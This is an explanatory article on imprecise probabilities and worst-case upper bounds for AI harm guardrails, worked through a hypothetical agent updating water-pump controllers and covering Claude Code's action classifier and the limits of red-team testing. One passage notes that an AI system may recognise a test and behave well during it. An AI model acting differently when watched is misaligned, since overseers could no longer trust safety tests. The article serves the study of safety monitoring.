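# Imprecise probabilities and worst-case upper bounds in AI harm guardrails

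## Why a guardrail might use a bound instead of a single probability

A guardrail is a check that can refuse an AI system's action or answer before it takes effect. One kind estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and refuses the action if that probability is too high. Developers can compare these estimates with what actually happens when the harm is common, but they have little or nothing to compare them with when it is rare or has never happened. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious check, which considers every explanation of the data that remains plausible and refuses the action if even one of them makes harm too probable. The guardrail then uses an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a single best estimate. Such bounds are part of the theory of imprecise probabilities, which uses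 a set of probability distributions (a credal set) when the evidence does not justify choosing one.

### From a proposed action to a refusal

Guardrails already run in commercial products. Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's AI models write and run software, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each of the model's actions first and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The experimenters could compute these percentages because they had planted the commands and so knew the right answer in every case.

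Suppose an AI agent maintains the computers of a city's water supply and proposes to install an update on the pump controllers. Before the agent started work, its designers defined a harm event, H, that either occurs or does not, in this case the loss of water pressure in any district within a day of the update. They also set a cutoff, C, the highest probability of H they will accept. A guardrail that works with explicit probabilities estimates the probability of H if the update goes ahead, given the current circumstances. It allows the update if the estimate is at or below C. Otherwise, it refuses, and the agent has to propose something else or call a person.

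In a Bayesian system the estimate comes from hypotheses, each of them a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise and how likely harm is. Every hypothesis has a prior probability, the weight it carries before the system takes the data into account. It also has a likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data that the system in fact observed. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all hypotheses add up to 1, gives the posterior probability:

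posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

If two hypotheses each have a prior probability of 0.5 and the data are four times as probable under the first, their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Each hypothesis also implies a probability of the harm H. The average of these harm probabilities, weighted by the posteriors, is called the posterior predictive probability of H.

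A guardrail can compare this average with the cutoff, and a recent design does something close to that. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that approximates a single Bayesian posterior. Its guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it, compared with staying silent, would raise the logarithm of the odds of H by at least a set threshold. The designers are to choose that threshold conservatively, to allow for estimation errors. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, from the nonprofit LawZero (2026), adds that the same predictor could block harmful actions by other AI systems. The theorems do not establish whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. The analysis also assumes that withholding is the safe choice, but a pump controller left without its update may be open to attack.

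### What a clean record can show

The obvious way to check whether a guardrail is right to put the probability of harm at one in a million is to count how often harm occurs. If harm has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no harm occurs, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, since any larger p would make a harm-free record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

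In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons reporting series of operations without a death to use this "rule of three". In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent causes such a reaction in about 0.15% of patients, so showing that the new one is no worse would require about 2,000 patients without a reaction. Supporting an upper limit of one in a million would require about three million trials without an event.

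A clean test record also does less to distinguish between two hypotheses about the harm rate when harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test in which a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts. This result multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence. When the hypotheses are a given rate and half that rate, 100,000 clean independent trials cannot halve the odds on the higher rate if it is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Testing is more informative when the rates are higher. For a harm rate of 1 in 100 against half that rate, 458 clean prompts are enough to reduce the odds tenfold.

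Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some equipment was required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 paper and concluded that, for some systems, engineers still cannot credibly claim to meet the requirement before operation. Cheap computing allows far longer simulated tests, but it is then uncertain whether the test equipment is reliable and recognises failures when they occur.

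The trials also have to be comparable. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the chance that an AI system's next output contains a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. A developer can check the bound repeatedly without invalidating it. In the basic version, comparable means that each test input is an independent draw from the distribution the system will face in use. An extension allows a different mix of tasks if the developer knows how the two differ. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists reasons why AI tests fall short of this: conditions in use differ from those of the test, attackers think of things the testers did not, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well during it. He concludes that developers should also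 assess risk case by case, at the moment of action.

For a harm without precedent, n is zero, so the chance of a clean record is 1 for every value of p, and the record can't rule any of them out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour, which at least gives an argument a target to meet. AI alignment research has no base rates to compare with such a figure and no workable list of the ways a system can fail.

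A Bayesian system can still produce a point estimate, but the prior largely determines it. With the 167 patients, a uniform prior, which treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand, gives an average risk of about 0.6%. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior centred on the known risk of the old agent, which gives 0.022%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 27 on identical data. The old agent's long record provides good grounds for the second prior, but an AI agent attempting something for the first time may have no such predecessor.

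### The committee

Bengio and colleagues introduce their 2024 proposal by imagining a committee of wise people who must decide whether an action is too dangerous. Each member has a theory of the world (a hypothesis), and all the theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which member. Averaging the members' harm probabilities is in effect a vote with equal weights, which works as long as the member with the correct theory is in the majority.

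Suppose nine members of a ten-member committee estimate the probability of harm at 0.001 and the tenth estimates it at 0.5. The average is about 0.05, so the action goes ahead if the cutoff is 0.1. If the tenth member is right, the committee has accepted a 50% chance of harm.

If the committee acts on its members' highest estimate, that estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's, which is among those compared. The committee does not need to know which member is right, or how likely each is to be right, but one of them must hold the correct theory.

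Hypotheses are not equally credible, and a large enough set will include one that predicts catastrophe from every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the posterior to limit which hypotheses count, and they prove a theorem that bounds the risk of excluding the true one. The drawback is that the guardrail refuses a harmless action when the most pessimistic remaining hypothesis wrongly predicts harm. Their paper lists controlling this overcaution first among its open problems.

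### Three hypotheses, two answers

The pump controller update shows where the two methods differ. Suppose the guardrail has three hypotheses: the update is sound, it occasionally conflicts with older hardware, or the pumps depend on undocumented software that the update may remove. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
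|---|---|---|---|
| Sound update | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| Occasional conflict | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Hidden dependency | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The average harm probability is about 0.0021 and the maximum is 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.01, a guardrail permits the update if it uses the average and refuses it if it uses the maximum.

The hidden dependency accounts for about 96% of the 0.0021 average, even though its posterior is only 0.01. The decision therefore depends on whether 0.01 is the right weight. If the posterior were just under 0.05, the average would cross the cutoff and the guardrail would refuse the update. Anyone who relies on the average has to be able to tell a one-in-a-hundred hypothesis from a one-in-twenty hypothesis, which is a fine distinction to draw about undocumented software. The maximum is 0.2 at either weight, but it depends on which hypotheses are included.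 If the hidden dependency is excluded as too implausible, the maximum falls to 0.001 and the update goes through.

Past installations would quickly settle the matter if there were any. Sixty trouble-free installations of the same update on the same kind of pumps would cut the odds of a hidden dependency against a sound update by a factor of about 650,000, since each one multiplies the odds by 0.8 and 0.8 to the sixtieth power is about 0.0000015. A hypothesis this alarming can keep a posterior of 0.01 only where comparable trials are few, or where the first failure would do too much damage for anyone to run them, and people want a bound for those cases.

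The figure 0.0021 is also an odd description of the risk, because it implies about two failures in 1,000 such updates, which we wouldn't expect under any of the three hypotheses. If the agent learned nothing along the way, there would be practically no failures if the update is sound and about 200 if there is a hidden dependency. The average is still the right figure for weighing expected harm, provided that the weights are right, and this is the best argument for using it.

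Winkler and colleagues illustrate that argument with the case of co-author Smith's newborn daughter, the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.00023. With that "conservative" figure, the probability that the child was ill is 1.8%; with the average false-positive rate under their own prior, it is 5.3%. Being cautious about the false-positive rate, rather than about the probability of illness, made the illness look less likely. They conclude that analysts should be open about the whole distribution and not use worst cases as inputs. A guardrail that takes the maximum avoids this error because it maximises the probability of harm itself, not an input to it. But their general point still applies if refusing the update can also do harm, since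 H then covers only the harm from allowing it.

Taking the maximum doesn't require exact weights, but it does require that the true hypothesis, or one at least as pessimistic about this action, be on the list and stay there. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this requirement is just as demanding, because verifying that the list contains an adequate model of the world means solving the safety problem the bound was supposed to address. If so, the bound only shifts what must be justified from the weights to the choice of hypotheses, and it is unclear whether trusting the 0.2 requires knowing less than trusting the 0.0021.

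## Credal sets and upper and lower previsions

The 0.2 in the pump example is an upper probability, the highest probability that any distribution in a set gives to an event. Philosophers and statisticians developed the theory of such sets to describe beliefs that the evidence does not make precise. The theory includes methods for deriving bounds from a set and revising them when data arrive, but it gives much less guidance on which distributions belong in the set.

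### From a set of distributions to two bounds

Suppose a person knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about another. A Bayesian who has to give a single number usually assigns heads a probability of 0.5 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an alternative that assigns 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other. The range comes from a credal set, which the entry compares to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion, similar to the one Bengio and colleagues imagine.

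The philosopher Isaac Levi began defending credal sets in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he held that people who decline to name a probability may be perfectly clear about their own beliefs and judge that any number would be arbitrary. Levi required a credal set to be convex, meaning that if the distributions p and q belong to the set, so does every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. Most definitions also require the set to be closed, so that it includes its boundary and some member attains the highest expected value.

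The smallest convex set that contains the three pump hypotheses also contains all their weighted averages, so within it the probability of harm takes every value from 0.000001 to 0.2, including the earlier average of 0.0021. The two bounds are

lower P(H) = min p(H)

upper P(H) = max p(H)

with p ranging over the credal set. Every member gives H and not-H probabilities that add up to 1, so the member with the highest probability for H has the lowest for not-H. This gives the conjugacy relation:

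upper P(H) = 1 − lower P(not-H)

An upper probability of harm of 0.2 is the same as a lower probability of 0.8 that no harm occurs. But the upper probabilities of different harms do not necessarily add up. If one hypothesis gives a burst pipe a probability of 0.2 and a power cut a probability of 0, and another gives the reverse, each harm has an upper probability of 0.2. The upper probability that one or the other occurs is also 0.2, not the sum of 0.4.

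A convex set usually has infinitely many members, but finding the maximum probability of H doesn't require checking them all. A mixture of p and q gives H the probability λp(H) + (1 − λ)q(H), which lies between p(H) and q(H). The maximum therefore occurs at an extreme point, a member that is not a mixture of two others. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* that, for a set built from M models, it is enough to compare M numbers. This shortcut depends on p(H) being linear in p. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, is not linear in p. Its maximum can lie in the interior of the set, and finding it takes an iterative search.

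### From probabilities to expected values

A decision often depends on how bad each outcome is as well as how probable it is. If f assigns a number to each outcome ω, its expected value under p is the sum of p(ω)f(ω) over all outcomes. The lower prevision of f is its lowest expected value over all p in the credal set, and the upper prevision is the highest. When f is 1 if H occurs and 0 otherwise, these are the lower and upper probabilities of H. The conjugacy relation becomes upper E(f) = −lower E(−f).

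Previsions can provide information that the probabilities of events do not. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, imagines flipping a soup can that may land top up, top down or on its side. He constructs two credal sets with identical bounds for all three outcomes, including a probability of 0.25 to 0.60 for landing on its side. Now consider a bet that wins 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands top down. Its upper prevision is 0.45 in the first set and 0.35 in the second, because when "side" has probability 0.60, "top down" can have probability 0.15 in the first set but must have probability 0.25 in the second.

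A guardrail that compares the probability of harm with a cutoff needs only the upper probability. If designers also want it to weigh the harm from an update against the harm from leaving the pumps without one, it needs the upper prevision of the difference between the two harms, because two separate upper probabilities may not be enough.

Whether credal sets should be convex is open to dispute. Levi argued that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out the compromises between them. But mixing can destroy independence, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose two valves fail independently, each with probability 1/3 under one hypothesis and 2/3 under another. An even mixture gives each valve a failure probability of 1/2 but gives their joint failure a probability of 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would imply, so the mixture is a hypothesis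 that nobody proposed. Including it does not change the maximum probability of joint failure, since 5/18 lies between the original values of 1/9 and 4/9.

Convexity has practical consequences for AI licensing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who can observe only how AI models behave and wants to design licences that attract every compliant provider and deter the rest. The paper proves that this is possible only if the non-compliant distributions of evidence form a credal set. If the set of these distributions isn't convex, a provider may be able to pass by switching at random between two models that would each fail.

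### Buying prices and selling prices

Bounds on probability can also be interpreted as betting prices, without starting from a list of distributions. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for an event as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs, meaning the price at which the person would either buy or sell it. Cedric Smith in 1961, and later Peter Williams, allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. Peter Walley developed this idea into a general theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In Walley's reading, the lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Wheeler gives the example of someone who would buy a one-euro ticket for up to 30 cents and sell it for 70 cents or more, but has no obligation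 to do either at prices in between.

Some combinations of prices are irrational because they guarantee a loss. Suppose an engineer would pay 0.15 for a ticket on H and 0.90 for a ticket on not-H. Anyone can sell the engineer both tickets for 1.05, and exactly one ticket will pay 1, so the engineer loses 0.05 whatever happens. A set of prices avoids sure loss if no finite combination of the bets it commits a person to guarantees a loss.

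Coherence is a stronger requirement. Suppose the engineer would pay 0.3 for a ticket on a burst pipe and 0.2 for a ticket on a power cut, where the two cannot happen together, but only 0.4 for a ticket that pays if either happens. These prices don't guarantee a loss. Yet the two separate tickets pay exactly what the combined ticket pays, and the engineer is willing to give 0.5 for them. Coherence requires the engineer to raise the third price to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* sets out three conditions for a coherent lower prevision:

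- lower E(f) is at least the smallest value that f can take
- lower E(f + g) ≥ lower E(f) + lower E(g)
- lower E(λf) = λ × lower E(f) for every λ > 0

The price of 0.4 violates the second condition.

The envelope theorem connects these prices with credal sets. The credal set of a lower prevision contains every distribution whose expected values never fall below it. The lower prevision is coherent if and only if it equals the lowest expected value in that set for every gamble. Coherent prices are therefore exactly the bounds on expected value over non-empty sets of distributions. Different sets can produce the same prices. For example, the three pump hypotheses alone give the same bounds as the convex set that includes their mixtures.

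A guardrail that takes the maximum over a list of hypotheses therefore gives a coherent bound, whatever is on the list. This rebuts the criticism that worst-case probabilities are inconsistent, but it provides no evidence that the bound is correct. A lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 are also coherent, as are the bounds from a set of hypotheses that are all false. Coherence also doesn't help an engineer decide whether to include the hidden dependency in the list.

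### Updating every member

To update a credal set on evidence E, the usual method applies Bayes' rule separately to each member that gave E a positive probability and then takes the new minimum and maximum. For harm, the upper bound becomes

upper P(H | E) = max [p(H and E) / p(E)]

Walley's version, the generalized Bayes rule, starts with a bet on f at price μ that lapses unless E occurs. The lower prevision of f given E is the value of μ that makes the bet's lower prevision zero. The two versions agree when the lower probability of E is above zero.

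Suppose the engineers cannot settle on a probability of 0.01 for the hidden dependency and instead use every value from 0.01 to 0.05. They then inspect the controllers for undocumented scripts. The inspection has a 50% chance of finding one if there is a hidden dependency and a 5% chance otherwise. If it finds a script, the interval becomes 0.092 to 0.345. If it finds nothing, the interval becomes 0.005 to 0.027.

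Bayes' rule updates each distribution in the credal set, but it does not weight the distributions by how well they predicted the evidence. A distribution that gave the evidence a very low probability stays in the set and can still determine the maximum. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues differs in this respect.

### A thousand trials without harm

Walley introduced the imprecise Dirichlet model in 1996 for inferences from counts when there is no prior information. With only two outcomes, harm and no harm, a standard Bayesian prior for the harm rate has two settings. One is its mean, t. The other is its strength, s, which works like a number of imaginary earlier trials. After k harms in n real trials, the probability of harm on the next trial is

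(k + st) / (n + s)

Walley's model fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, which gives an interval from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, a record of 1,000 trials without harm gives a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/1,002, or about 0.002. With no trials at all, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

The imprecise Dirichlet model's upper probability of harm does not depend on how people classify the outcomes. After the same record, it is 0.002 whether the designers use two categories, harm and no harm, or divide harm into nine kinds and use ten categories in total. With a uniform prior, the same data give a probability of harm of 1/1,002, or about 0.001, for two categories and 9/1,010, or about 0.009, for ten. The model's consistency is useful for AI harms because different teams would list them in different ways.

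The choice of s is harder to justify. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, recommends 1 or 2. If s is close to zero, the model treats a short run of data as nearly conclusive, and as s grows without limit, the effect of any fixed amount of data shrinks to nothing. A value of at least 1 makes the interval wide enough to include the answers of several standard Bayesian and frequentist methods. These arguments use no facts about pumps or AI agents. When no harm has occurred and n is large, the upper probability is almost proportional to s, so choosing 1 instead of 2 roughly halves the bound.

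The model doesn't solve the shortage of data either. With s = 2, an upper probability of one in a million requires about two million harmless trials, not far below the three million required under the rule of three. For an action without precedent, the upper probability is 1, a vacuous bound that would forbid nearly everything.

### What else the same record could mean

Statisticians have other ways to express uncertainty about a harm rate, and the 1,000 harmless trials show how they differ from a credal set.

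The rule of three gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 0.003. The 95% means that if many teams each ran 1,000 trials and calculated an upper limit this way, at least 95% of the limits would be no lower than the true rate. The 0.003 is a limit on the rate, whereas the 0.002 from the credal set is the highest probability that any member gives to harm on the next trial. The two approaches sometimes agree. Bernard describes a 1964 result on confidence limits for the next observation. No single prior reproduces both the lower and the upper limit, but the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 does.

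A probability distribution over the harm rate gives some rates more weight than others. Starting from a uniform distribution, 1,000 harmless trials leave most of the weight on rates close to zero. The average is about 0.001, and that number alone determines the decision about the next trial. Supporters of this approach can reply that the distribution still records how much evidence there is. One head moves the estimate for an unknown coin from 1/2 to 2/3 but hardly changes the estimate for a coin with a long record of balanced tosses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this difference in stability gives no reason to prefer betting on the well-tested coin, because the expected winnings are the same. A credal set does not weight its members, so the lack of evidence remains visible in the bounds.

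The imprecise Dirichlet model is a set of distributions over harm rates. Its upper probability of 0.002 is therefore the highest average rate under any distribution in the set, not the highest rate that the data allow. Under the most pessimistic distribution, there is about a 41% chance that the true rate is above 0.002. A designer who wants to guard against high rates, rather than high averages, has to treat each rate as a separate hypothesis and decide which ones the data have ruled out.

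Dempster–Shafer theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes, which can include sets that leave the question open. To match the example, 1,000/1,002 would go to "no harm" and 2/1,002 to "harm or no harm". The belief in harm is the weight that specifically supports it, which is 0. The plausibility of harm also includes the uncommitted weight, so it is about 0.002. These are the same bounds as before. Every belief function is the lower bound of some credal set, but some credal sets have lower bounds that are not belief functions, because a belief function has to meet stricter conditions than a coherent lower probability. A belief function also assigns numbers only to events, so it could not separate Wheeler's two sets for the soup can. The theory has its own rule for combining separate bodies of evidence, which differs from updating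 each member of a credal set by Bayes' rule.

### Dilation

In the inspection example, one result widened the interval and the other narrowed it. Sometimes every possible result widens the interval, an effect called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published a systematic study of dilation in 1993.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose probability of heads, q, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Every member of the credal set gives the fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads. An observer then reports only whether the two coins landed the same way up. The probability that the fair coin shows heads becomes q if they did and 1 − q if they did not. Both values range from 0.1 to 0.9, so either report widens the probability from exactly 0.5 to that whole interval.

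Dilation looks like a defect. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a decision. The philosopher Roger White objects that the report seems irrelevant to the fair coin. He also argues that people who know they will hold a particular probability interval tomorrow, whatever they learn, should already hold it today.

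Defenders reply that the report is irrelevant only if q is exactly 0.5. A match would be strong evidence of heads to someone who knew that q was 0.9, and of tails to someone who knew that it was 0.1. Each member of the set updates correctly, and the members disagree after the report because they have different values of q. Defenders answer White's second argument by arguing that the two possible future states differ, even though the interval is the same in both. After a match, the member with q = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9; after a mismatch, it gives heads 0.1. Each member's present probability is still the average of its possible future ones. Others suspect the examples themselves, including Hart and Titelbaum, who argue that learning an "if and only if" statement produces unintuitive results even with precise probabilities.

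These replies work reasonably well when credal sets are used to describe belief, but less well when a guardrail uses only the upper probability. Suppose every member of the credal set gives an update a 0.01 probability of harm, and a warning sensor is right with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, whether or not harm is coming. A warning raises the upper probability of harm to 0.083. An all-clear also raises it to 0.083, because the sensor may be wrong nine times out of ten. With a cutoff of 0.05, the guardrail would allow the update without consulting the sensor but refuse it after either reading. If the designers can establish that the sensor is at least as good as chance, an all-clear leaves the upper probability at 0.01, and the guardrail would still allow the update. Designers therefore need to know something about a source of information before they let it influence the bound.

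### Belief inertia

Evidence can also leave a credal set unchanged. Evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a fixed factor. If the set contains every prior probability from 0 to 1, the prior odds range from zero to infinity, and multiplying them by any positive factor gives the same range, so the posterior interval still runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the evidence favours the opposite hypothesis by a million to one, a member that began with a probability of 0.999999999 still has a probability of about 0.999, and members that began closer to 1 end up with higher probabilities than that.

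Walley accepted this result. He called completely uninformative bounds "rather trivial models" and thought it fitting that nothing useful came out of them. He advised starting close to ignorance instead, as the imprecise Dirichlet model does. Its probability interval for the next trial starts as 0 to 1, but all its priors have the same modest strength s, so the data soon outweigh every one of them. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

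Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, sees a more general problem for people who adopt credal sets in order to include every opinion compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the ways out of inertia seem to require restrictions that do not come from the evidence. The value of s is a clear example, because it makes learning possible but does not itself come from data.

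Another remedy is to drop priors under which the observed data were extremely improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this idea, which draws on work by Wilson and Cattaneo, but says it needs further development. Bengio and colleagues do something similar, but they drop hypotheses rather than priors and use posterior probabilities to do so.

In the pump example, the upper probability of harm can depend heavily on the threshold designers use to drop priors. The set here contains every possible division of prior weight between just two hypotheses, a sound update and a hidden dependency. The probability of sixty trouble-free installations is almost 1 if the update is sound and, as before, about 0.0000015 if there is a hidden dependency. Updating every prior leaves the upper probability of harm at 0.2, because some priors put nearly all their weight on the hidden dependency.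 If the designers drop every prior that gave this record a probability below one in a hundred, the remaining priors put at most about 0.99 on the hidden dependency, and the upper probability of harm after updating is about 0.00003. If they set the threshold at one in a million instead, they drop none of the priors and the upper probability is still 0.2.

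## Gamma-minimax and other rules for acting on a set of probabilities

A guardrail needs a decision rule to determine whether an upper probability of harm of 0.2 should lead to refusal. When different hypotheses favor different actions, a decision-maker can guard against the worst case, compromise between the hypotheses or leave the choice open. Gamma-minimax guards against the worst case by choosing the action whose maximum expected loss across the hypotheses is smallest. A guardrail that compares the highest probability of harm with a cutoff follows this rule, provided that the loss from refusing is the same under every hypothesis.

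### The lowest worst case

Suppose a decision-maker has a set of probability distributions, traditionally written Γ (the Greek capital gamma), and several possible actions. The loss from each action depends on how things turn out. Gamma-minimax takes the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set gives to each action, and picks the action for which this figure is lowest:

choose a to minimise max E_p[loss(a)], with p ranging over Γ

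The maximum here is the upper prevision of the loss. Economists and philosophers usually count gains instead of losses and call the rule Γ-maximin, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

If Γ contains a single distribution, Gamma-minimax is the ordinary Bayesian rule of minimising expected loss. If Γ contains every distribution, it includes one that puts all its probability on the worst outcome, so the rule becomes plain minimax, which minimises the worst possible loss. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended plain minimax in 1950 for problems with no known prior distribution. In the pump example, the Bayesian rule uses a harm probability of 0.0021, Gamma-minimax uses 0.2 and plain minimax uses 1.

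Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe the rule as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set to make the decision-maker lose. They acknowledge that people rarely face such an opponent and usually know only that the true distribution is somewhere in the set. They answer the charge that the rule is too pessimistic by noting that it often leads to the same action a Bayesian would choose with a "maximum entropy" prior, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, and that few people consider such priors pessimistic. This defence depends on the set, because including one very pessimistic hypothesis, like the one in the pump example, can lead to a very pessimistic decision.

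Much of the theory also assumes that the action does not affect which outcome occurs. Troffaes (2018) states this assumption in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. It suits bets on the weather, but a guardrail refuses actions in order to change what happens. The examples below use the usual remedy, which is to assign each action its own probability of harm under each hypothesis.

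### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that no single probability distribution can explain. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, present it with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person names an urn and a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. People typically do not care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn whose proportions they know.

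Let b be the person's probability of drawing black from the unknown urn. Preferring black from the known urn implies that b is below 0.5. Preferring red from the known urn implies that 1 − b is below 0.5, so b is above 0.5, a contradiction. Using a set of distributions removes the contradiction. If b ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and the person judges each bet by its lowest expected winnings, a bet on either colour is worth $30 with the unknown urn and $50 with the known one.

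Gilboa and Schmeidler asked which patterns of preference amount to following this rule. They used six axioms:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same sure result, in the same proportions, does not change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: no option is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.
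- Monotonicity: an option that is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all options.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published the final version in 1989, prove that preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if they rank options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

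Uncertainty aversion is the distinctive axiom. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin and bets on black from the unknown urn if it lands heads, and on red if it lands tails. This wins with probability 0.5 whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth only $30. The standard independence axiom for a single distribution rules out this gain from hedging, because it requires a person who is indifferent between two bets to be indifferent between either bet and a mixture of the two. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken that axiom to apply only to mixtures with sure results.

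The theorem supports the rule more than it supports any particular set. It derives the set from the person's preferences, not from the urn's contents. A person who values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at $45 acts on a probability range of 0.45 to 0.55, and one who values it at $10 acts on a range of 0.1 to 0.9. Both satisfy the axioms and have the same information. Engineers who cite the theorem to support a guardrail therefore still have to explain why the hidden dependency belongs among their hypotheses.

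### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Let r be the cost of refusing an action, and let L be the loss if the guardrail permits the action and harm occurs. Refusing costs r under every hypothesis. Permitting has an expected loss of L × p(H) under distribution p, so its highest expected loss is L × upper P(H). Gamma-minimax refuses exactly when this is greater than r, which means when

upper P(H) > r/L

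Applying a cutoff C to the maximum probability is therefore the same as using Gamma-minimax when C = r/L. If a water company estimates that delaying the update would cost $20,000 (r) and that a loss of pressure would cost $2 million (L), its cutoff is 0.01.

The same derivation applies to the average harm probability, which a Bayesian would also compare with r/L, so the two methods differ only in the probability they use. Plain minimax would refuse whenever harm is possible and L is greater than r, as would a guardrail with a vacuous bound.

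Under this formula, a designer who uses one cutoff for every action assumes that r is the same for all of them. Delaying a cosmetic change to a control panel does almost no harm, so r is small and the cutoff should be low. Delaying a repair to a failing pump does more harm, so r is high and the cutoff should be higher. Estimating these harms doesn't require judging which hypotheses are plausible, but people's estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. In the pump example, lowering the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.001 would make a guardrail that uses the average refuse the update too.

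Expected loss may also be the wrong measure for catastrophes. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that rules based on expected loss still average over outcomes, so they may accept a known severe risk.

### When refusing can also cause harm

The derivation fails if the cost of refusing depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose the update closes a security hole in the pump controllers. Under hypothesis A nobody knows about the hole, and under hypothesis B attackers do. The following probabilities of harm are invented.

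| | If the guardrail permits | If the guardrail refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A guardrail with a cutoff of 0.015 refuses the update because the probability of harm from permitting it could be as high as 0.02. Gamma-minimax compares the worst-case probability of harm under both options and permits the update, because the probability of harm from refusing it could be as high as 0.03. The cutoff does not account for harm from refusing, and neither does any other design that treats withholding as safe, including the predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed in 2026.

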